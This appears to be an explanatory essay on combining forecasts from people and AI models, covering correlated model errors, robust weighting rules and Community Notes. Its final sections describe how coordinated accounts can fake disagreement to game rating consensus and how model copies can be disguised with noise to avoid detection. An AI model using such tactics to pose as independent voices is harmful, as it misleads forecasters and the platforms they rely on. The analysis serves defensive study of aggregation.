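Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 yes/no questions from Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models saw each question and some background, but no news. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), and the average correlation between models' errors was 0.77. The models may have learned some outcomes in training, but the correlation was 0.78 after excluding the 27% of questions that all three got right with near-certainty.

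The three models count as about 1.2 independent models under the formula. Spiro gives 1.3, which is the limit as more such models are added, and calls the models "a single oracle with noise".

That conclusion is too strong, because errors measured this way include the luck of the outcome. Suppose the bridge's true chance of opening on time is 0.50, and two forecasters each miss that figure by about 0.10, independently of each other. If it opens, both have an error of around −0.5, and if it stays shut, both have an error of around +0.5. The outcome adds a variance of 0.25 to each forecaster's error, and their own mistakes add only 0.01. Their measured errors therefore have a correlation of

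0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01) ≈ 0.96.

The formula would count three such forecasters as 1.03, although their mistakes are completely independent.

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026), a study of stock tips, has the same weakness. Zhang collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks and found an error correlation of 0.96. When all three made a call on the same stock in a calm market, they all said "buy" 97% of the time. Models that always say "buy" are always right or wrong together, so the high correlation shows that they agree but doesn't show that they overlooked something they could have known.

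A better measure would compare each forecast with the best probability available at the time. Nobody can observe that probability, but a much more accurate forecaster can help bound the effect of luck. On Spiro's questions, the Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.084, against 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. If the community's whole score was unavoidable luck, the reported figures imply a correlation of about 0.5 between the models' own mistakes, and if none of it was, the correlation stays at 0.77. The three models then count as between 1.2 and 1.5 independent forecasters. This estimate is rough because it ignores any outcomes the models had learned in training. The community could also follow the news, so the models may have shared some mistakes only because they all lacked the same articles.

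Correlation also doesn't measure any error that is the same on every question. All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts doesn't remove this bias.

Spiro compares the 0.77 correlation with the typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, citing a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick. The comparison is doubtful unless the human figures include luck in the same way. If people made independent mistakes of about 0.20 on Spiro's questions, their measured errors could still correlate at up to 0.68. A fair test would score individual people and models on the same questions by the same method.

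Other evidence suggests that people's errors vary more than those of AI systems. Carro and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts of groups of 2 to 16 members. The people were more diverse but less accurate than the models, and mixed groups did better than groups of only people or only models.

### Error minus disagreement

The benefit of averaging, which the first section worked out for the bridge, doesn't have this problem. For an equal-weight average,

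group's squared error = members' average squared error − average squared distance between the members' forecasts and the group's.

We can prove this by writing each member's error as the difference between their forecast and the group's average forecast, plus the group's own error. When we square and average these errors, the cross terms cancel because differences from an average add up to zero.

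The last term measures disagreement. It doesn't include the outcome, so anyone can calculate it before the bridge opens, and luck doesn't affect it.

Spiro's models look less alike on this measure. An error correlation of 0.77 implies that two models' forecasts typically differed by about 27 percentage points. Averaging all three models' forecasts would have given a Brier score of about 0.150, better than the best single model's 0.161.

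Disagreement helps a group only if it doesn't reduce accuracy too much. If Ana added random noise to her forecasts, the group would disagree more, but its members' average error would rise by more than their disagreement. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors, not as "mere spread among the estimates". Carla supplies 60% of the disagreement in the bridge group, but whether she improves its forecasts depends on her accuracy.

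In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five AI models. They used 113 yes/no questions from a 2025 Metaculus contest. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that the researchers had trained to forecast. Every model used research gathered in advance. The researchers scored all 101 possible divisions with at most three forecasts from any one model.

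The best mix took two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Grok ranked third in accuracy on its own but was the hardest to replace. The table shows how much the score fell when the researchers removed each model and chose the best mix of the others. Always forecasting 50% scores 0, and perfect forecasts score 100.

| Model removed | Points lost |
|---|---|
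| Grok 4 | 1.7 |
| Specially trained gpt-oss-120b | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | Less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Less than 0.1 |

Gemini and GPT-5 gave such similar forecasts that either could replace the other, while Grok's forecasts differed more. The researchers measured that difference by comparing the forecasts directly, so luck doesn't inflate it.

The test used only 113 questions, though, and the researchers both chose the best mix and scored it on them, so Grok's lead could partly be luck. They gave no confidence intervals, and they work for a forecasting company that has an interest in combining models. The general point doesn't depend on Grok, since Turkmen and colleagues prove that picking the most accurate models is always best when their errors are independent, but not always when they aren't.

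### Do abler models err more alike?

The largest comparisons use multiple-choice tests, where the right answer is fixed in advance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one set of questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

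More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. On the 71-model set, when both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they gave the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often. Coming from the same company added 2 points. On the 349-model set, accuracy added about 5 points, less than sharing a company (7) or a basic design (8).

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and subtracted the agreement that the models' accuracy would produce by chance. Without this correction, accurate models would look more alike than they are, because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions.

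Newer models also share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI judges choose the better of two replies. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy with an error correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Five smaller open models averaged 66% accuracy with a correlation of 0.20. On a second set of questions, the two groups were closer in accuracy (71% against 65%), but the gap in correlation was almost as large (0.60 against 0.29), so accuracy on the task can't fully explain it.

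Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the trend, because good models will all be marked wrong on the same questions. If the key is wrong on 3% of two-choice questions and the judges' real mistakes are independent, judges who score 92% would have an error correlation of about 0.32, while judges who score 66% would have one below 0.02. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing 1% to 10% of the answers hardly changed their results, but they ran that check on the weaker judges, where it should make little difference. A faulty key is less likely to explain the trend in Goel and colleagues' data. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, got only 51% of one set of their questions right, and at that accuracy a few wrong answers in the key add almost no correlation.

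Having the equivalent of more independent judges doesn't guarantee greater accuracy. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five weaker models raised this to 3.8. Majority votes were right 90.0% of the time with the six models and 91.5% with all eleven, but 93.3% with only GPT, Claude and Grok.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Most leading models learned from much of the same public text, so they may have learned the same errors. Spiro found some support for this by comparing the models' bias on five topics with that of Metaculus forecasters before ChatGPT's launch. The correlation was 0.87, which could mean that the models picked up human biases from what people had written. But with only five topics, the correlation could be due to chance.

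Numerical estimates avoid the problem of luck but still don't reveal why models make the same mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 15 small and medium-sized open models for rough estimates of various quantities. Across questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two answers from different models. Averaging thirty answers from one model typically reduced its error by only 1.7%, because nearly all the error came from what the model got wrong about each question rather than from randomness in each answer. The researchers say that shared training text, features of the questions and mistakes in the answer key would all produce this pattern, although the few suspect entries they found in the key had little effect.

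Some questions also mislead almost everyone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it looked attractive. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

Question difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the trend toward shared errors. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each question was for the weaker judges, the correlation among leading models barely changed.

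Developers may also make models more alike by tuning them in similar ways after the initial training. Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend among models tuned to follow instructions, but those models also differ from others in ways besides tuning. Hossain and colleagues tested tuning directly by training three small models on about 200 examples, and the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Leading models go through far longer tuning, so this result doesn't rule out an effect.

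Shared search results can't be the only cause of shared mistakes, because Spiro's models had no search, but they could add to them when every system reads the same few articles. A direct test would give the same models identical evidence and then separate evidence, but Schneider and Schramm's attempt, described in the previous section, gave no clear answer. Xu and colleagues recommend that researchers report both how different the models are and how much their evidence overlaps.

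Choosing models from different companies reduces shared mistakes less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues found that leading AI judges from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as three Gemini models had with one another (0.40). Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of open models check true and false claims. In one version of the test, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. In another version, that rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families.

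The reason is that shared errors depend on accuracy as well as correlation. If two checkers each accept a share p of false claims, they both accept the same one at a rate of

p² + r × p(1 − p).

If two AI systems each err on 20% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both err on 9.8% of cases. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Lowering each system's error rate to 15% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%.

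How models write may be a better guide to which ones share mistakes than who made them. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how well one model's replies help a compression program shorten another's. Among 38 models, pairs whose replies had less structure in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, even after the researchers accounted for the replies' meaning and the models' ability. Choosing five models whose replies had little structure in common gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority votes than choosing five of similar ability. The link was modest, and it doesn't show what caused the errors.

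### When people consult the same AI

People can lose their independence by asking the same AI for advice, even if they never speak to one another. Suppose a hundred people and an AI each make independent errors of about 0.20, and each person then moves halfway toward the AI's forecast.

Each person's typical error falls from 0.20 to 0.14, so everyone has a good reason to ask the AI. But every forecast now includes half of the AI's error, which raises the correlation between people's errors from 0 to 0.5 and the typical error of their average from 0.02 to 0.10. Even if the AI's error were only 0.10, the average would still be off by about 0.05.

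The advice is less harmful in real crowds because people's errors aren't fully independent even without it. If the hundred people's errors already had a correlation of 0.2, their average would be off by 0.09 without the AI. Moving halfway toward an AI with an error of 0.10 would reduce the error to 0.07, as long as the AI didn't share the crowd's mistakes.

Xu and colleagues cite a preregistered study in which AI assistance made individuals' forecasts more accurate, even when the researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident. The evidence that AI assistance harms crowds is weaker. Zhang cites research showing that trading in hard-to-analyse companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT's launch, as it would if more traders relied on the same models.

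Spiro looked for the effect on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved toward the AI forecasts, but they also moved toward the truth. After accounting for that, forecasters moved 0.23 points toward the AI for every 10 points of difference, which is too little to distinguish from zero.

This is weak evidence that AI had no influence, because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. By the study's figures, a reliable test would need about 1,300 questions, not the 500 that Spiro suggests. The study also compared forecasts from before the launch with the first ones after February 1, 2023, when probably few people were using AI to forecast. It took the AI's opinions from later models. Metaculus forecasters were far more accurate than those models, so they had little reason to follow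 them. They have more reason now that the best bots are nearly as accurate as professional forecasters.

In the bridge example, the two AI systems have 40% of the weight in a plain average. If Ana, Ben and Carla each move halfway toward the AI forecast of 0.80 before submitting their own, the average rises from 0.66 to 0.73. The AI systems then determine 70% of the result, and if they are copies, that 70% comes from a single model.

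## Which rules hold up when the correlations are unknown?

Suppose the two AI systems in the bridge example are copies of one model, and someone adds three more copies that also say 0.80. Nobody has learned anything new about the bridge, so the combined forecast shouldn't move. Most rules fail this test:

| Rule | Before | With three more copies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Inverse-Brier weights | 0.68 | 0.73 |
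| Log-odds pool, extremized by 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Market, all copies share the original 200 units | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Market, each new copy brings 100 units | 0.53 | 0.59 |

The plain average moves because the model's share of the votes rises from two fifths to five eighths. The larger group is also less reliable. By the previous section's formula, it counts as only 2.3 independent contributors, compared with about 3.6 for the original five.

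Weighting by track record doesn't help, because each copy of the model has the same good score. Inverse-Brier weighting therefore counts one record five times, and the model's share of the weight rises from 46% to 68%. Extremizing makes this worse because it treats agreement as a sign of separate evidence. The median limits the damage from a few extreme forecasts, but it moves furthest here because five of the eight contributors now forecast 0.80.

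The market price depends only on how much money backs each opinion, so splitting the same 200 units among copies doesn't change it. In practice, the price could still move if other traders saw five accounts buying and mistook them for five separate opinions.

In a debate, copies of an AI system have no votes, and repeating an argument doesn't strengthen it. But an advocate with more copies can produce more drafts and choose the most persuasive one. If the judges are also copies of one AI system, counting their verdicts is no safer than counting their forecasts.

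A rule can pass this test and still be inaccurate. A rule that always gives 0.50 passes, and so does a market that puts 60% of the weight on Carla, who has the worst record.

### Weights that allow for correlation

If an organiser knows how contributors' errors are correlated, the best weights follow from a method that John Bates and Clive Granger studied in 1969. It uses the covariance of two people's errors, which is their correlation multiplied by both typical errors. Suppose two unbiased estimates have error variances V₁ and V₂ and covariance C. If the first gets a weight of w and the second gets 1 − w, the combined estimate has an error variance of

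w²V₁ + (1 − w)²V₂ + 2w(1 − w)C,

which is smallest when

w = (V₂ − C) / (V₁ + V₂ − 2C).

In an earlier example, two engineers estimated how many days remained until the bridge opened, with typical errors of 10 and 20 days. Their best weights depend on the correlation:

| Correlation | First engineer | Second engineer | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 8.9 days |
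| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 9.8 days |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 10.0 days |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 8.9 days |

The weight in the last row is negative because, with a correlation of 0.8, the second engineer usually errs in the same direction as the first, but by more. If the first says 60 days and the second says 75, both are probably too high, and the formula gives 55. With this weight, the second estimate is as valuable as an independent one.

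The weakness is that someone has to estimate the correlation. If the estimate is 0.8 but the true correlation is 0.3, the resulting weights give a typical error of 13.0 days, compared with 12.4 for a plain average and 10 for the first engineer alone.

The best weights are most sensitive to the assumed correlation when contributors are nearly alike, as AI systems often are. If two engineers' typical errors are 10 and 11 days, the second engineer's best weight is 0.04 when the correlation is 0.90 and −1.44 when it is 0.98. Using −1.44 when the true correlation is 0.90 gives a typical error of 12.3 days, worse than either engineer alone.

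Adding contributors also means estimating more weights. If there are k + 1 contributors, n past questions and errors that follow a bell curve, estimated weights have an expected squared error of

1 + k / (n − k − 1)

times the minimum. With 20 past questions, the error is 27% above the minimum for five contributors, 58% for eight and 280% for fifteen.

For probability forecasts, luck in the outcomes inflates the measured correlations and makes the best weights harder to estimate, but it doesn't change what those weights are. It adds the same amount to every variance and covariance, so it raises the error of every weighted average equally.

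With accurate correlations, the method nearly passes the copies test. Suppose the humans and AI systems all have the same typical error, the AI systems' errors have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, and all other errors are independent. The pooled forecast is then 0.627 with two AI systems and 0.629 with five.

### Learning the weights from past AI forecasts

A learned pool uses the weights that would have worked best on past questions, without estimating the correlations. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested this with forecasts from 70 language models on ForecastBench. They sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions that all its members had answered. In each group, they learned the weights on half the questions and used the other half to test whether two weaker models could together match the best one.

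In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the best model. This overstates the benefit of pairing, because a group of 18 models contains up to 136 such pairs, and the researchers identified the successful ones by their test scores. With learned weights, 28% of all 1,121 pairs matched the best model, compared with 6% with a plain average. Using up to five models instead of two barely helped.

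Some of the gain from learning the weights probably comes from correcting a bias rather than from combining opinions, because the weights didn't have to add to 1. In one group, the best pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a weight of 0.45, and Mistral Large, with a weight of 0.23, so two forecasts of 0.80 became a pooled forecast of 0.55. Lowering forecasts like this suits ForecastBench, which includes sets of questions such as "Will it rain in both cities?" and "Will it rain in the first city but not the second?", at most one of which can resolve to "yes".

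Peng and colleagues tried to rule this out by recalibrating each weaker model on its own. The best recalibrated model did as well as the best pair in only 2 of the 16 groups, so bias doesn't explain everything. But they didn't recalibrate the strongest model, which would have been a fairer comparison for the pairs.

Learned pools also need past questions whose answers the models don't already know. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* collected forecasts from 15 models, without web search, on 254 yes/no questions from Manifold. Only 94 of the questions resolved after every model's training data ended. On those 94, the results were:

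| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Always answering 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Plain average | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

Logistic regression gives each model one weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. It beat the plain average by a wide margin overall but did better on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its lead came from large gains on a few questions. It was barely better than always answering 0.50, which beat every individual model.

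Nine of the regression's 15 weights were negative. The largest weights, positive or negative, tended to go to the models whose errors were more independent of the others', not to the most accurate models. That fits the theory of covariance weights, but a simpler explanation is possible. A formula based only on the difference between Gemini Pro's forecast and Claude Haiku's scored 0.243. Its forecasts always fall between 0.27 and 0.73, so it may have done well mainly by avoiding confident mistakes.

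The regression learned its weights from 160 older questions, whose answers may have been in some models' training data. Eleven models had questions that resolved before their training data ended, and all eleven were more accurate on these, by 5 to 26 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second on the original set of questions but ninth on the 94 uncontaminated ones. Weights learned from contaminated questions can therefore favor models that memorized the answers.

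### Preparing for the worst case

With no past questions to learn from, an organiser can choose the rule whose worst case is least bad, an approach called robust aggregation. In *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017) compare a rule's answer with the forecast of someone who has all the contributors' evidence and knows how it fits together. The rule's regret is the largest expected squared gap between the two across the possible arrangements of evidence.

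If the correlations can take any form, no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.25, and always answering 0.50 guarantees a regret of at most 0.25. Two experts may both say 0.50 even though together they know the answer, as in the earlier example of the matching coin flips.

Better guarantees need an assumption, for example that one of two experts knows everything the other knows. A plain average then has a worst-case regret of 0.0625, which occurs when one expert knows the answer and the other knows nothing, leaving the average off by 0.25. The best possible rule cuts the regret to about 0.0225 by giving more weight to forecasts near 0 or 1, but this makes the rule easy to exploit. If one expert says 0.60 and another says 0.95, the second gets 83% of the weight and the result is 0.89, even if the second is lying or overconfident.

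A decision-maker may know how reliable each source is but not how the sources are correlated. For this case, *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) proves that if there are two possible truths and two possible actions, following the single best source and ignoring the rest gives the best guarantee.

Suppose a city will keep its ferry running after June only if the bridge will be late, and either outcome is equally likely. Five advisers are each right 70% of the time, whether or not the bridge opens on schedule. The city's chance of choosing correctly is:

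| Advisers' errors | Following the majority | Following one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 84% | 70% |
| Identical | 70% | 70% |
| Worst case | 50% | 70% |

In the worst case, three of the five advisers are wrong half the time, with a different three each time, and all five are right the other half. Each adviser is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is right only 50% of the time. Following one adviser guarantees 70%, and by the theorem no strategy can guarantee more. If the errors are in fact independent, the city gives up 14 points of accuracy by following one adviser instead of the majority.

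That is a lot to give up to guard against such an unlikely pattern of errors. The theorem also doesn't mean that a probability forecast should rely on one person, because a forecaster can choose from many probabilities, and with more than two actions the best strategy can use several sources, each for the comparison it is best at.

Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin take a less pessimistic approach. According to de Oliveira and colleagues, Levy and Razin limit how uncertain the correlation can be and consider the worst case after seeing the forecasts instead of before.

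Robust rules have not yet shown an advantage with AI forecasts. Peng and colleagues tried four, including one from *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026). For two forecasters, that rule averages the log-odds and multiplies the result by 1.12. The four rules matched the strongest model for 3% to 4% of pairs, compared with 6% for the plain average. But the rules are designed to limit the damage in bad cases, and the test measured how often they did well.

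### One vote per model family

A simpler defence is to average the forecasts within each family of related models, then count each family once. For the bridge, this gives the 0.625 from the first section, however many copies are included. It gives 0.65 with inverse-Brier weights or the median, and 0.70 with the extremized pool.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as a family. Peng and colleagues reduced 313 model set-ups to 91 families, grouping versions of GPT-5 that differed only in their prompts but counting GPT-5 Mini separately. Grouping by company would have left far fewer. As the previous section explained, neither choice guarantees independence.

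Giving each family a single vote also discards information when its members differ. As a compromise, the organiser can give related systems a combined vote equal to their effective number. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, two systems get 1.4 votes, five get 1.9, and the total never exceeds 2.5 however many there are. The bridge forecast is then 0.64 with two AI systems, 0.66 with five, and at most 0.67 with more. If the correlation is unknown, the organiser can instead cap each family's share of the weight. A 30% cap gives a forecast of 0.64 with either two systems or five.

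Grouping also fits the theory of robust aggregation. De Oliveira and colleagues show that sources whose correlations are known can be treated as one source, so only the correlations between groups remain a concern.

Turkmen and colleagues choose models one at a time without using family labels, adding whichever provides the most new information beyond the models already chosen. In one of their examples, nearly all the strong GPT models in a group got a medical question wrong, while a vote among weaker models from four companies got it right. On three sets of test questions, their method beat choosing the most accurate models, but it needs past questions with known answers.

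### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, tries to discount like-minded contributors without knowing who they are. Volunteers write notes about misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the calculation, which Meta also uses. It models each rating, from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful", as

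overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

Each viewpoint is a position on a single scale, which a program works out from past ratings. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for its support, and its helpfulness score stays low. A rater in the middle of the scale has a viewpoint of 0, so the helpfulness score shows how much that person would like the note. Notes typically need a score above 0.40 to appear.

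This rule should resist simple copying, because five identical AI raters would share one viewpoint and their agreement would be weak evidence of broad support. But the rule scores notes rather than probabilities, and a claim that both sides accept may still be false. It also leaves most notes unpublished. By January 2025, volunteers had written 1.85 million notes, of which 7.9% had "helpful" status and 88% still needed more ratings.

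Attackers can fake the disagreement that the rule depends on. In simulations with X's data, Selvam and colleagues showed that coordinated accounts can build rating histories that make them look like opponents, then all support the same note. Of the notes with at least ten ratings and below-median scores, up to 10.7% could have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten coordinated ratings. The analysis covered only the core formula, not X's other safeguards, and X has since added defences. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes.

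Attackers can also block helpful notes. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings. The code filters out raters who often disagree with the final decisions, and this worked while bad raters were rare. Once about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they thought were helpful, their ratings began to change the decisions that the filter relies on, and no helpful notes were published. Even with honest raters, the simulated system left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished. These results depend on assumptions about how people rate notes.

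*Needs More Ratings* (2026) notes that nobody has formally established what this kind of rule guarantees, so evidence about it has to come from tests. X has also changed the system since these studies collected their data, for example by adding a second scoring model in late 2025.

AI systems now write many of the Community Notes on X, but people still rate them. A company could therefore run a hundred copies of an AI writer without gaining any votes in the ratings. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers supported an 86% increase in the number of helpful notes shown.

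Studies differ on whether AI or people write better notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 13% of AI-written notes and 18% of human ones earned "helpful" status, although the AI notes collected fewer ratings because of a timing disadvantage. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) found the reverse, with 14.1% for AI and 9.0% for people.

### Can answers alone expose hidden copies?

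Careless copying is easy to catch, because two accounts that match to the nearest percentage point on dozens of varied questions almost certainly share a source. That source could be a market price rather than a model. Excellent forecasters also tend to agree, so merging accounts with similar forecasts can penalise accuracy.

A developer can disguise copies with little loss of accuracy by adding random noise to their forecasts. Noise of about 5 percentage points worsens each copy's expected Brier score by only 0.0025, and averaging five copies cancels most of the noise. Selvam and colleagues simulated a more elaborate disguise, in which accounts built whole histories of disagreement.

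De Oliveira and colleagues prove that sources with a common origin can show any pattern of correlation, so no set of answers, however varied, can prove that two accounts are unrelated.

Merging similar accounts also gives Carla a new way to move the pooled forecast. On a site with public forecasts, she could open an account and copy Ana's answers for a year, until the site treats the two accounts as one family. If she then enters 0.40 on the bridge question from the new account, Ana's family averages 0.50 instead of 0.60, and the pooled forecast falls from 0.625 to 0.60. To prevent this, the site would have to find out who owns each account and which model, if any, it uses.
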